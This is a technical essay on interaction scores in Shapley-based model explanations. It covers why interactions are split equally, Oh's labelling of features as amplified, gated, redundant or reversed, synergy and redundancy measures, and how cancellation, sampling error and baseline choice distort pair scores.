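The symmetry axiom also has a strict condition, which no two features in the three-feature game meet. Only feature 1 has an effect alone, and features 2 and 3 differ once feature 1 is present (0.8 against 0.5). So the axiom by itself doesn't require any two scores in this game to be equal. Yet the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 3) get the same score under every index covered so far.

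The other axioms explain why both features get the same credit. We can split the game into two parts, one with only feature 1's separate effect of 0.5 and one with only the interactions. By the dummy axiom, the first part adds nothing to any pair score. In the second part, features 1 and 2 have identical roles, so by symmetry they get equal credit. By linearity, the full game's scores are the sums of the two parts' scores, so feature 1's separate effect leaves the credit equal.

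Dhamdhere and colleagues use the relabelling form of the axiom. If A and B exchange roles, the pair still consists of A and B, so its score must stay the same. The pair must therefore have the same interaction score in the earlier games "A stronger" and "B stronger".

The direction disappears because the index assigns one number to an unordered pair. The axiom doesn't require this, since a directed score, the effect of one feature when the other is present, also satisfies it. That score is 0.8 for A given B in the first game and 0.8 for B given A in the mirror image, as relabelling requires. Someone who wants directed scores can therefore keep the axiom.

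### Where the equal shares come from

SHAP interaction values divide the interaction equally between the two features. In the "A stronger" game, half of the interaction of 0.2 goes into A's row of the table and half into B's. The diagonal holds the separate effects, 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, so the rows sum to the Shapley values, 0.7 and 0.2.

The table could instead put 0.15 in A's row and 0.05 in B's. The diagonal entries, which are whatever remains of each Shapley value, would then be 0.55 and 0.15 and would no longer match what each feature does alone. The halves fit because the Shapley values have already divided the interaction equally. This becomes visible when the Shapley value is written in terms of pure interaction terms:

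$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

The formula splits each group's term equally among its members. According to *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015), Shapley derived his better-known formula from this one in 1953. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) credit the economic interpretation to Harsanyi, who in 1959 described the terms as dividends that each group distributes to its members.

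The equal shares follow from the four axioms for single features. The proof uses unanimity games. In the unanimity game u_S, the output is 1 if every member of S is present and 0 otherwise.

1. Every game equals the constant v(∅) plus the sum of m(S)·u_S over all nonempty groups S, and no other coefficients work.
2. In u_S, a feature outside S never changes the output, so the dummy axiom gives it 0. Take two members of S and any set that lacks both. Adding either one leaves the output at 0, so the game treats them alike and symmetry gives them equal scores. By efficiency the scores sum to 1, so each member gets 1/|S|.
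3. By linearity, a feature's score in the full game is the sum of its scores in the unanimity games, each multiplied by m(S).

Averaging over random orders gives the same equal split. In u_S, the member that enters last switches the output from 0 to 1 and receives the whole term, and each member is last in a fraction 1/|S| of the orders. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes both derivations. A rule that divides the terms with fixed nonnegative weights equals the Shapley value for every game if and only if the weights are 1/|S|. In a single game, other weights can give the same result, for example if the term they divide is 0. A rule that averages over orders is the Shapley value if all orders are equally likely. The paper also states the converse, but it is false for four or more features. For example, if four features start with equal probabilities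 for all orders, and the orders 1234 and 2143 become slightly more likely while 1243 and 2134 become less likely by the same amount, every score stays the same, because each feature still follows each possible set of predecessors with the same probability.

A three-player game from *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) makes a good check because one of its terms is negative. Player 2 earns 2 alone and the others earn nothing alone. The pairs earn v(1, 2) = 5, v(1, 3) = 6 and v(2, 3) = 7, and all three together earn 10. The nonzero terms and their shares are:

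| Group | m(S) | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | | 2 | |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | |
| 1, 3 | 6 | 3 | | 3 |
| 2, 3 | 5 | | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −6 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 10 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

The totals match the Shapley values that the paper computes from marginal contributions. Player 2 is the only one who earns anything alone, yet both players get 1.5 from their joint term. The symmetry axiom requires equal shares only inside the unanimity games, where players 1 and 2 are alike. Linearity then extends the equal division to every other game, including this one, where they differ. The equal shares therefore depend on linearity as much as on symmetry.

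### The case for equal shares

In a game where features are either present or absent, a pure interaction term exists only when all members of the group are present. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe their "interaction functions" as nonzero exactly when this condition is met. If A and B have an interaction of 0.2, removing either one eliminates all of it. The two features are interchangeable with respect to this term, so nothing in the game favours one of them. *Symmetry, mutual dependence, and the weighted Shapley values* (Casajus, 2018) calls such players mutually dependent and describes them as "only jointly (hence, equally) productive".

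On this view, any inequality between A and B appears in their single-feature terms, 0.6 and 0.1, which the full decomposition also reports. Giving A more of the 0.2 interaction score because it is stronger alone would count that strength twice.

I think the defence of equal credit holds even for negation, where grammar tells us that "not" acts on "good" rather than the reverse. Suppose the output is 0.8 for "good" alone, 0 for "not" alone, −0.7 for "not good", and 0 with neither word. The interaction is −0.7 − 0.8 − 0 + 0 = −1.5, and deleting either word removes all of it. Someone who saw only these four outputs, with the words hidden, could tell that one feature has a large separate effect and the other has none, but would need an extra assumption to divide the −1.5 on that basis.

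A rule could still favour one of two interchangeable features for reasons outside the game, so interchangeability alone doesn't prove that their shares must be equal. Under any fixed positive weights, two players' payoffs move in the same direction if only their joint productivity changes. Casajus finds that, among these weighted rules, only the Shapley value, which uses equal weights, guarantees this when their individual productivities also change by the same amount.

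For example, if the separate effects of A and B each rise by 0.4 and their interaction falls by 1, both features lose 0.1 of credit under equal shares. Under an 80/20 split, A loses 0.4 and B gains 0.2, although the change affected both features in the same way. This is a good reason to divide the interaction equally when no other information is available.

Lundberg and colleagues also offer some evidence about people's intuitions. They showed 34 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk a decision tree for disease risk, in which the risk is high only for patients with both a fever and a cough. For such a patient, the risk rises from 20 to 80, and the participants chose how to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal division. Fewer people gave more to fever, which the tree checks first, and fewer still gave more to cough.

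This is weak support for dividing interactions equally in general. The two symptoms have identical roles in that model, so the symmetry axiom alone requires equal credit. The paper's second model, where a cough also adds 10 points of its own, would have been a better test, but the participants saw only the first.

Il Idrissi and colleagues are more sceptical of the axiomatic approach. They argue that the axioms only govern how a method summarises the game, that their relevance to explaining a model is debatable, and that efficiency is the only property that really matters. Dehez likewise describes the Shapley value as more of a normative tool, because it builds in equal treatment of equals. Fairness is a reason to treat workers or business partners equally, but not features such as age and smoking status.

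However, the interchangeability argument doesn't depend on fairness. Efficiency alone would allow A to receive any share of the 0.2, from none to all. The equal split is a sensible default for a game that contains no information about which feature contributed more to the interaction, but it doesn't measure how much each one contributed.

### Where the defence fails

The defence works for the complete set of pure interaction terms. These terms rebuild the game, so they preserve everything the game contains about dominance in either sense. The effect of feature i when the features in T are present is

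$$v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} m(R \cup \{i\}).$$

In the earlier game where A removes B's effect, the terms are 0.9 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.4 for the pair. With all three numbers, a reader can see that A dominates, because adding the pair's term to each single-feature term gives 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

The defence fails when someone shows only the pair scores, for instance in a ranked list of the strongest interactions or a heatmap with an empty diagonal. Such a display leaves out the single-feature scores, which were supposed to reveal the imbalance. A ranking by size gives the same rank to all the earlier games with an interaction of −0.4. This is a fault of the display more than of the index, because an explanation of order 2, as Dhamdhere and colleagues define it, includes the single-feature scores along with the pairs.

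With more than two features, the imbalance between two of them can be in any term that contains one but not the other, so comparing their single-feature terms isn't enough. In the three-feature game, features 2 and 3 both have a single-feature term of 0, but feature 2 has an interaction of 0.3 with feature 1, while feature 3 has no pairwise interaction with it. To compare features 2 and 3, we therefore have to include their interactions with feature 1.

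A table that stops at pairs may also fail to show the single-feature terms. Substituting the pure interaction terms into the definition of a SHAP main effect gives

$$\Phi_{ii} = m(i) + \sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| \ge 2}\left(\frac{1}{|S|} - \frac{1}{2}\right)m(S).$$

Two-way terms cancel out of a feature's main effect, but one sixth of every three-way term that includes the feature is subtracted, and the fraction approaches one half for very large groups. Suppose a game has four features and only two nonzero terms, m(1) = 0.1 and m(1, 3, 4) = 0.9. The main effect of feature 1 is 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, while feature 2, which contributes nothing, has a main effect of 0. The row sums, 0.4 and 0, still show that feature 1 matters more, but its standalone effect of 0.1 appears nowhere in the table. Shapley–Taylor scores of order 2 would report the 0.1 directly. Looking at the single-feature terms therefore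 works only if the chosen index reports them without mixing in larger terms.

### What could justify unequal shares?

Since the members of a pure interaction term are interchangeable within it, a reason to divide it unequally has to come from somewhere else.

The features' separate effects, which are part of the game but not of the interaction term, are one possible basis for an unequal split. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) describes proportional Shapley values, which divide each term among its features in proportion to their separate effects. A would get about 0.17 of the 0.2 and B about 0.03. This method gives up linearity, so adding an unrelated separate effect of B to the model would reduce A's share of the interaction. It is also open to the objection that it counts the separate effects twice.

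An ordering or a set of weights can come from outside the game. Dehez explains that such weights are meant to account for asymmetries that the game doesn't include. If an analyst believes that A causes B and always lets A enter first, B gets the entire interaction, so A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.3. The symmetry axiom must then be dropped, because two features with identical roles in the game could get different scores. The result also depends on whether the analyst is right about the order, which can't be checked from the values of v.

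Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object to equal shares with the example of a loan applicant whose score improves after opening a checking account and clearing a poor credit history. They argue that the account deserves more credit if it has to change first for the interaction to take effect. A game in which features are only "present" or "absent" can't represent how an interaction builds up between the baseline and the input, so the values in between provide new information about the model.

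With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 for both features, the models x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ each output 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. They therefore define the same game v, and the interaction is 1 in both. Halving either feature in the first model halves the output. In the second model, halving x₁ reduces the output to 0.25, while halving x₂ reduces it to 0.5. No score computed from v alone can detect this asymmetry, because v is the same for both models.

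Belahcen and Mussard use these intermediate values to divide the term. They prove that their method returns the equal split m(S)/|S| if each feature moves from baseline to input in a single step. Categorical features have no valid values between the two, so for them the method interpolates between the model's outputs at the endpoints, which adds no new information about how the model responds to that feature.

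## Which different behaviours of a tabular model get the same score?

Consider two rules that each use two inputs, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The OR rule outputs 1 if at least one input is above 0.5, and the AND rule outputs 1 only if both are. In a single-author preprint from August 2026, Oh looks at the OR rule where both inputs are high and at the AND rule where x₁ is high and x₂ is low. With a marginal baseline, the two games are:

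| Rule and instance | Neither kept | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | Both | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR, both high | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 |
| AND, x₁ high, x₂ low | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 |

The OR and AND games both have a pair score of −0.25, but dominance by removal is mutual in the OR game and one-way in the AND game. In the OR game, either input is enough to produce a 1, so each makes the other unnecessary. In the AND game, the low x₂ fixes the output at 0 whatever x₁ is, so x₂ removes x₁'s effect. But x₁ doesn't remove x₂'s effect, because with x₁ kept, x₂ still lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.

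The Shapley value of x₁ is also the same in both games, at 0.125. Only x₂'s numbers differ, with a Shapley value of 0.125 under the OR rule and −0.375 under the AND rule.

(The match also depends on which output one explains. For classifiers, Oh explains the probability of whichever class the model predicts. The AND rule predicts 0 here, so this convention would flip all of its signs and make the interaction +0.25. It would still cancel x₁'s standalone effect, which would then be −0.25.)

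### Four model evaluations per feature

Oh's method compares one feature with all the others taken together. It draws background rows from the training data and, for each row, runs the model on four inputs: the instance itself, the instance with feature i taken from the row, the row with feature i taken from the instance, and the row itself. Averaged over the rows, these outputs are v(N), v(N∖{i}), v({i}) and v(∅). The method then takes three differences:

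- the standalone effect, v({i}) − v(∅)
- the in-context effect, v(N) − v(N∖{i})
- the effect of the remaining features, v(N∖{i}) − v(∅)

The interaction effect of feature i is its in-context effect minus its standalone effect. This is a second difference in a game with two players, feature i and the block of all other features. It equals the sum of all pure interaction terms that contain i.

None of these quantities is new, as Oh acknowledges. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) call the standalone and in-context effects "pure" and "full". The pure effect leaves out all of a feature's interactions, the full effect counts each of them completely, and the Shapley value splits each one equally among the features involved. In their model of Californian house prices, median income on its own accounts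 for almost none of the variation in the predictions, but its full effect is strong because it interacts with latitude and longitude.

The two effects are also cheap, because they need only four values of the game.

### Six labels

What Oh adds is a set of rules that turn these numbers into a label for each feature in each prediction. The rules use a threshold τ, the smallest effect that counts as relevant, which by default is a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output over the background rows. They apply in this order:

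1. Inactive: neither the standalone nor the in-context effect exceeds τ in size.
2. Standalone: the interaction effect is no larger than τ, or no larger than a tenth of the bigger of the two effects.
3. Reversed: the standalone and in-context effects both exceed τ and have opposite signs.
4. Amplified: the in-context effect is larger in size than the standalone effect.
5. Redundant: the in-context effect is smaller, and the remaining features alone move the output in the feature's direction by at least half the size of the interaction effect.
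6. Gated: the in-context effect is smaller, and the remaining features don't make up for the loss in this way.

The method repeats the labelling on 300 random resamples of the background rows and reports the most frequent label and how often it came up.

Here is what the rules give for x₁ in some simple two-input functions:

| Function and instance | Standalone | In context | Remaining feature | Interaction | Label of x₁ |
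| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ + x₂, both 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | standalone |
| AND, both high | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | amplified |
| OR, both high | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | redundant |
| AND, x₁ high, x₂ low | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | gated |
| 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂, both 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.28 | −0.6 | −0.48 | reversed |

The redundant and gated rows differ only in the effect of the remaining feature. In the gated row, x₂ is labelled amplified, unlike x₁, because its effect grows from −0.25 alone to −0.5 in context. The same score of −0.25 therefore describes a reduced effect for x₁ and an amplified effect for x₂.

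The labels don't fully determine which feature dominates, though. In the earlier game with v(A) = 0.9, v(B) = 0.4 and v(A, B) = 0.9, A removes B's effect. Both features are labelled redundant, although A's effect falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and B's falls from 0.4 to 0. Both features are also labelled redundant in each of the other three games with an interaction of −0.4. To see which feature dominates, one has to compare the in-context effects themselves.

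The labels are more informative for the game modelled on the word "not", where v(A) = 0.1, v(B) = 0.6 and v(A, B) = 0.1. In this game B is gated, and A is reversed if τ is below 0.1, because A's effect changes from 0.1 alone to −0.5 when B is present.

### The mechanism test

Oh tested whether different methods can name the mechanism acting on x₁ when the right answer is known. The right answer comes from the function and the kind of instance, and not from the labelling rules. There are eight kinds of instance:

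- amplified: AND with both conditions met, and 3x₁ switched on by a high x₂
- gated: the same two functions with x₂ low
- redundant: OR with both inputs high, and the maximum of x₁ and x₂ with both high
- reversed: 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂ with x₂ above 0.8
- standalone: an additive function

Oh used 15 instances of each kind and repeated the test with three random seeds. Oh fitted a random forest, an XGBoost model (another type of tree ensemble) and a small neural network to noisy data from each function.

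The simplest competing method inferred the mechanism from the signs and sizes of the pair's k-SII score and x₁'s first-order score. A second version also used the sign of x₂'s first-order score. A third applied Oh's labelling rules to k-SII scores. It used the sum of all other features' scores in place of the effect of the remaining features, and checked only whether that sum had the same sign as x₁'s score.

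| Method | Overall accuracy | Amplified | Redundant | Gated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-SII, x₁ and pair score only | 0.49–0.50 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| k-SII, plus sign of x₂'s own score | 0.91–0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| k-SII, plus summed scores of all other features | 0.88–0.91 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Oh's method | 0.86–0.88 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The first row understates how well the simplest competitor could do. Its overall accuracy is about 0.50 because it never gave the labels "redundant" or "gated", and those cases make up half of the test. If it had labelled all of them redundant, it would have been right on half of them and reached about 0.75 overall, which is a fairer figure to compare with the new method's 0.86–0.88.

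The second row shows that the information missing from the pair score is in the features' individual scores. The OR and AND examples have the same pair score and the same score for x₁, but x₂'s standalone effect is +0.25 in one and −0.25 in the other. A table of SHAP interaction values includes that effect on its diagonal. The full set of scores therefore usually reveals the mechanism, which the pair score alone doesn't, and k-SII beat the new method when the full set was used.

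Oh points out that this version of k-SII required knowing which feature was x₁'s partner. Not needing to know this is a real advantage when there are dozens of features, but the version with summed scores didn't require it either and did at least as well as Oh's method. The same construction did worse with TreeSHAP interaction values, reaching only 0.80–0.81 and missing most of the reversed cases.

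The methods that could recognise gated cases at all did so with accuracies of only 0.73 to 0.81. Oh doesn't explain this, but the rules may be the cause. For example, a function might output 3x₁ if x₂ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ is low, x₂ switches x₁ off, but keeping only x₁ lowers the average output from 0.75 to 0.3, and keeping only x₂ lowers it to 0. Because both features push the output down, the rules return "redundant". If x₁ was below average in about half of these instances, about half of them would be misclassified while the AND instances were classified correctly, and the accuracy would be close to 0.75.

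"Redundant" is not obviously wrong here. Compared with an average row, a low x₁ and a low x₂ both reduce the output, and x₂ makes x₁'s contribution unnecessary. So whether a feature is redundant or gated depends partly on the reference, not just on the rule the model follows.

### Nearly equal SHAP values, different labels

Nobody knows the right labels on real data, so Oh tested whether features with almost the same SHAP value get the same label. The test used random forests on four datasets (medical charges, wine quality, Californian house prices and bike rentals), with 60 predictions each. That gave 3,360 entries, each a feature in one prediction. Oh kept the 812 entries with a label other than inactive and a frequency of at least 0.8 in the resampling. They included 3,993 pairs from the same dataset whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%.

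Between 45% (medical charges) and 57% (house prices) of these pairs had different labels. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 in two wine predictions. Its interaction effect was 0.008 in one, with the label "standalone", and 0.078 in the other, with the label "amplified".

Each pair consists of two entries, often from different predictions, rather than two interacting features, so the result is about single SHAP values and not interaction scores. The most common label covers about 47% of the 812 entries, so two entries picked at random would have different labels somewhere between 55% and 71% of the time. This estimate is rough because it pools the four datasets. Matching entries by SHAP value therefore makes different labels only modestly less common.

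In a second analysis that supports this, Oh trained a classifier to predict the label from SHAP quantities. The SHAP value alone gave an accuracy of 0.37, worse than always guessing the most common label. Adding the feature's main effect and total interaction raised this to 0.76. For the 170 entries that were either redundant or gated, those three numbers gave only 0.66, barely better than chance. Adding the summed SHAP values of the other features gave 0.96. As in the synthetic test, redundant and gated entries could be told apart from the Shapley output, but only by using the scores of other features.

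Oh also reports that interactions account for 42–79% of the explained effect across six datasets and six types of model. This range probably overstates their role, because the calculation takes the absolute value of the interaction effect for each background row before averaging, but averages the standalone effect before taking its absolute value. Noise therefore adds to the interaction part and partly cancels out of the standalone part. Oh notes elsewhere that single rows can show spurious interactions in tree models.

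### Smoking and body-mass index

The clearest real example in Oh's preprint is a random forest that predicts medical charges. Smoking is its most important feature. The standalone effect of smoking is about $18,800 and is essentially the same for all smokers, because it depends only on smoking status and the background data. The interaction effect changes sign at a body-mass index (BMI) of 30, the usual cutoff for obesity. It averages +$7,198 for smokers with a BMI of 30 or above and −$8,804 for smokers below 30.

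When the interaction is added to the standalone effect, smoking raises the predicted charge by roughly $26,000 for obese smokers and $10,000 for the others. The model has learned a single pattern, that smoking raises the charge more for obese people. The standalone effect averages over people with high and low BMI, so the interaction has to be positive for one group and negative for the other. The negative value therefore doesn't mean that a low BMI offsets part of the charge from smoking.

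Under the labelling rules, a typical smoker with a BMI below 30 would get the label "gated" with respect to smoking, unless the person's other features alone raised the predicted charge by about $4,400 or more. In a separate run, all five obese smokers got the label "amplified".

Finding this pattern doesn't require the labels. A signed pair score for smoking and BMI averages the same kind of difference, so it should change sign too. Averaging absolute values over customers, as Oh does to rank the pairs, hides the pattern. Smoking and BMI then get a strength of $3,464, far higher than any other pair, with no indication that the direction varies.

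The evidence for the size of the effect is limited, because the average for obese smokers comes from seven people. But Oh also checked the in-context effect directly by flipping each person's smoking status and recording the change in the prediction, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.96. An earlier version of the work reported a standalone effect of smoking near zero. Oh now attributes that result to a faulty rule that credited the effect only when smoking alone matched the full model's accuracy.

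### How reliable the labels are

Oh doesn't claim that the new method detects interactions better than existing methods, and it didn't in synthetic tests with eight features. Oh ranked all pairs of features by interaction strength and checked how many of the top pairs really interacted. On fitted models, the new method scored 0.86–0.91, k-SII 0.94–0.95 and TreeSHAP-IQ 0.91. The gap came mostly from functions with several interactions at once. When Oh resampled the background data, the new method's ranking of pairs was somewhat more stable than k-SII's.

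At the default threshold, where τ is 10% of the output's standard deviation, labels from a fitted model matched the labels that the same rules give on the true function in 95% of cases. This doesn't conflict with the accuracy of 0.86–0.88 for naming the mechanism, which is a different test. When τ was 1% of the standard deviation, the match dropped to 60–70%.

Correlated features cause a different problem. When x₂ was nearly a copy of x₁, XGBoost relied mainly on one of them, and x₂ got the label inactive in 72% of instances. Someone who expects two near-identical columns to show up as redundant would be surprised, but the label is correct about the model, which hardly uses x₂. (Replacing features with draws from similar rows, which should suit correlated data better, changed the importance rankings moderately and didn't improve the detection of interactions.)

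A label also summarises a feature's relation to all the others, so it doesn't show which one it interacts with. If one partner amplified the feature and another suppressed it, the label would be "standalone". The preprint includes no user study, so no one has yet tested whether the labels help people.

### Synergy, redundancy and independence

Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations*, had already proposed a way to separate kinds of feature relationships five years earlier. Their method describes a whole dataset rather than one prediction. It lists feature i's SHAP values over all rows as a vector pᵢ, and the SHAP interaction values of i and j as a vector pᵢⱼ. The synergy of i with j is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

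$$S_{ij} = \frac{\langle p_i, p_{ij}\rangle^2}{\|p_i\|^2\,\|p_{ij}\|^2}.$$

Synergy is the share of feature i's contributions that aligns with its interaction with feature j. The method then removes the synergistic part from both features' vectors and measures redundancy as how well the remainders align. Independence is the share left over, so the three shares sum to 1.

These scores are directed, since Sᵢⱼ and Sⱼᵢ can differ. But the interaction vector is the same for both features, because it comes from equally divided SHAP interaction values, so any asymmetry must come from pᵢ and pⱼ. Suppose a model computes x₁ + x₁x₂, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The SHAP values are x₁ + x₁x₂/2 for the first feature and x₁x₂/2 for the second. All of x₂'s contribution is interaction, so S₂₁ = 1. For x₁ the interaction share is 0.25/1.25, so S₁₂ = 0.2. The scores correctly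 show that x₂ matters only through x₁, and they differ because x₁ also has a main effect.

Ittner and colleagues ran only one experiment, on a synthetic function in which x₁ interacts with x₂ and with x₃, an exact copy of x₂. They found S₁₂ = 1.00 and S₂₁ = 0.79, and attribute the lower value to the copy. So a third feature can also make the two directions differ, and the difference is then weak evidence about which feature in the pair dominates.

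Synergy is a squared quantity, so it has no sign. An interaction that always opposes a feature's contribution counts as much as one that always reinforces it, so gating and amplification can both show up as synergy.

BCG Gamma's *FACET*, the software that implements the method, describes redundancy as naturally asymmetric too. Its example is that the number of bedrooms should be more redundant with house size than the reverse, because house size carries more of the information. The published formula doesn't support this reading. It defines redundancy as

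$$R_{ij} = (1 - S_{ij})\,\frac{\langle a_{ij}, a_{ji}\rangle^2}{\|a_{ij}\|^2\,\|a_{ji}\|^2},$$

where aᵢⱼ is what remains of pᵢ without the synergistic part. The fraction is the same in both directions, so redundancy can differ only if synergy does. Two features that don't interact always get equal redundancy, however much more information one of them carries.

Redundancy in this sense also differs from Oh's. If a model adds two identical columns, their SHAP values are identical, so Ittner and colleagues' method would treat them as fully redundant. With a marginal baseline, however, the columns don't interact, so Oh's rules would label both standalone. Shamail and McWhite found the same difference in a test with a noisy copy of a feature's cube, where correlation and mutual information detected the redundancy but SHAP interaction values didn't.

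In *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns*, Ontivero-Ortega, Fania and colleagues (2025) give unique, redundant and synergistic scores for individual rows. They measure how much adding a feature to different sets of other features reduces the prediction error, fitting a new model for each set. A feature's unique score is its smallest reduction, its redundancy is the reduction it achieves alone minus the smallest, and its synergy is the largest reduction minus the one it achieves alone. They choose the sets by their average reduction over the dataset, so the scores for a single row can be negative. In data on Alzheimer's mortality in 107 Italian provinces, ozone, PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) and nitrogen dioxide had the highest synergy. The models were linear regressions, in which no feature changes another's contribution, so every interaction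 score with a fixed or marginal baseline would have been 0.

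## When does the score misstate the interaction itself?

The OR and AND rules have the same pair score, −0.25, which is the correct size of the interaction in both cases. A pair score can also misrepresent the interaction itself, and any judgement about dominance based on it is then unreliable too.

### Interactions that cancel

Suppose a game has three features and its only nonzero pure interaction terms are m(1, 2) = 1 and m(1, 2, 3) = −2. The output is 1 when only features 1 and 2 are present, −1 when all three are present, and 0 otherwise. Feature 3 acts a little like "not" in front of "worth seeing", if we suppose the phrase is positive only when both words are present.

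Without feature 3, the second difference of features 1 and 2 is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. With feature 3, it is −1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = −1. The Shapley interaction index weights each context by 1/2, so the pair scores 0. The Banzhaf index and Faith-Shap also give 0, but Shapley–Taylor gives 1/3.

The pairs (1, 3) and (2, 3) each have a Shapley interaction index of −1, because their second difference is 0 without the remaining feature and −2 with it. No feature does anything alone, and features 1 and 2 affect each other with or without feature 3. But the table of SHAP interaction values gives every feature a main effect of 1/3, so a reader would conclude that each feature raises the output on its own, that features 1 and 2 don't affect each other, and that feature 3 interacts negatively with each of them separately. Someone who lists the strongest pairs and then asks which member of each pair dominates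 would never examine (1, 2).

Looking at single predictions revealed the change of sign for smoking and BMI. It doesn't help here, because the cancellation happens within one prediction.

A third-order score recovers the missing information. The triple's score is −1 − 1 = −2, so the second difference of (1, 2) is 2 lower with feature 3 than without it. Since the two differences average 0, they must be −1 with feature 3 and 1 without it. The n-Shapley values of order 3 make this conversion automatically, giving 1 for (1, 2) and 0 for the other pairs and the main effects. With more than three features, however, the triple's score is also an average over contexts, so opposite values can cancel in the same way.

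### Why reports usually stop at pairs

One reason to score pairs rather than larger groups is that there are fewer scores to read. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, which fit in a heatmap, but 19,600 triples. *SPEX* (2025) presents a method that finds interactions among more than 1,000 features if only a few of the interactions are strong, but it lists slow manual reading of the results as a limitation.

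Sampling error can also make the score misstate the interaction. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) analyses a standard estimator that reuses every sampled subset for every score. For groups of k ≥ 2 features, the paper's bound on the estimator's variance is proportional to n^(k−1) divided by the number of sampled subsets, where n is the total number of features. With 30 features, a triple therefore needs 30 times as many sampled subsets as a pair for the same bound.

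Thies and colleagues fit an ensemble of decision trees to sampled values of the game and compute exact interaction scores for the trees. They can then use the same samples to correct for the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower error than earlier methods, often by several orders of magnitude. Many of the tabular models were tree ensembles, which favours this approach, but it kept its advantage on other kinds of model. The correction helped with pairs in small and medium-sized games. For larger groups it sometimes increased the error even with many samples, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 features. Without the correction, two features that never occur on the same path through a tree get a score of exactly 0, whether they don't interact or the trees missed their interaction.

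Better estimates don't solve the problem of cancellation, because the exact index of (1, 2) in the example is 0.

Pair scores miss little if the model has few interactions among three or more features. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) suggest checking this by training a model that is a sum of functions of small groups of features and seeing whether it can match the original. On bike rentals, a sum of single-feature functions left 17.4% of the variation unexplained, compared with 6.59% for a neural network. Adding 20 groups of at most three features reduced the unexplained share from 17.4% to 6.23%. On photographs of 200 bird species, a neural network was 65.0% accurate, but a version that could combine only 3 × 3 blocks of neighbouring image patches was 46.8% accurate. Pair scores are likely to miss much more on the bird photographs than on the bike rentals.

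Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because two models can be equally accurate but use different interactions. The check is more convincing if the simple model reproduces the original model's predictions, which Enouen and Liu also allow.

### How correlated features change the score

The score depends on what replaces a removed feature, even when there are only two features and so no contexts to average over. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and both equal 1 in the prediction being explained. With a marginal baseline, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 0 and v(1, 2) = 1, so the interaction is 0. With a conditional baseline, knowing that x₂ = 1 raises the expected value of x₁ to 0.5, so v(2) = 0.5 and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.5.

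The conditional game thus contains an interaction with a feature that the model never uses. It also contains dominance by removal, since x₂ adds 0.5 alone and nothing once x₁ is present. Similarly, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) notes that a variable absent from a linear model always gets a marginal Shapley value of 0, but can get a nonzero conditional Shapley value if it depends on the other variables.

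When a model does combine its inputs, the baseline can even reverse the sign. Enouen and Liu work out the conditional game for the model x + xy, where x and y are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The interaction is

$$xy - \rho y - \rho x^2 - \rho y^2 + \rho.$$

With a marginal baseline it is xy + ρ, and with a fixed baseline of zeros it is just xy. For a prediction with x = y = 1, this gives:

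| Baseline | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |

The model and the prediction are the same in every cell. The marginal score rises with ρ because removing both features means drawing them jointly from the data, where their product averages ρ. The conditional score falls because each feature increasingly predicts the other, and this overlap subtracts from the synergy due to the product xy. At ρ = 0.5, the overlap and the synergy cancel exactly.

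Enouen and Liu also calculate the covariance between the conditional interaction and the output over the whole distribution. It is 1 − 4ρ², which is negative once the correlation ρ exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. They call the interaction redundant in that range, although the model still multiplies x by y.

Correlation between features can affect a score on real data even with a marginal baseline. Fumagalli and colleagues measured how much of the variance in predicted Californian house prices each group of features accounts for, and found a negative pure interaction between latitude and longitude. If the features were independent, each pure term in this game would be a variance, which can't be negative. The negative value therefore reflects how the features vary together in the data, and doesn't contradict the usual description of latitude and longitude as synergistic.

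### True to the model or true to the data?

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither marginal nor conditional replacement is right in general. Marginal replacement is true to the model because it gives credit only to features the model uses, so it suits someone who wants to know how the prediction would respond to a changed input. Conditional replacement preserves the correlations between inputs, which makes it true to the data.

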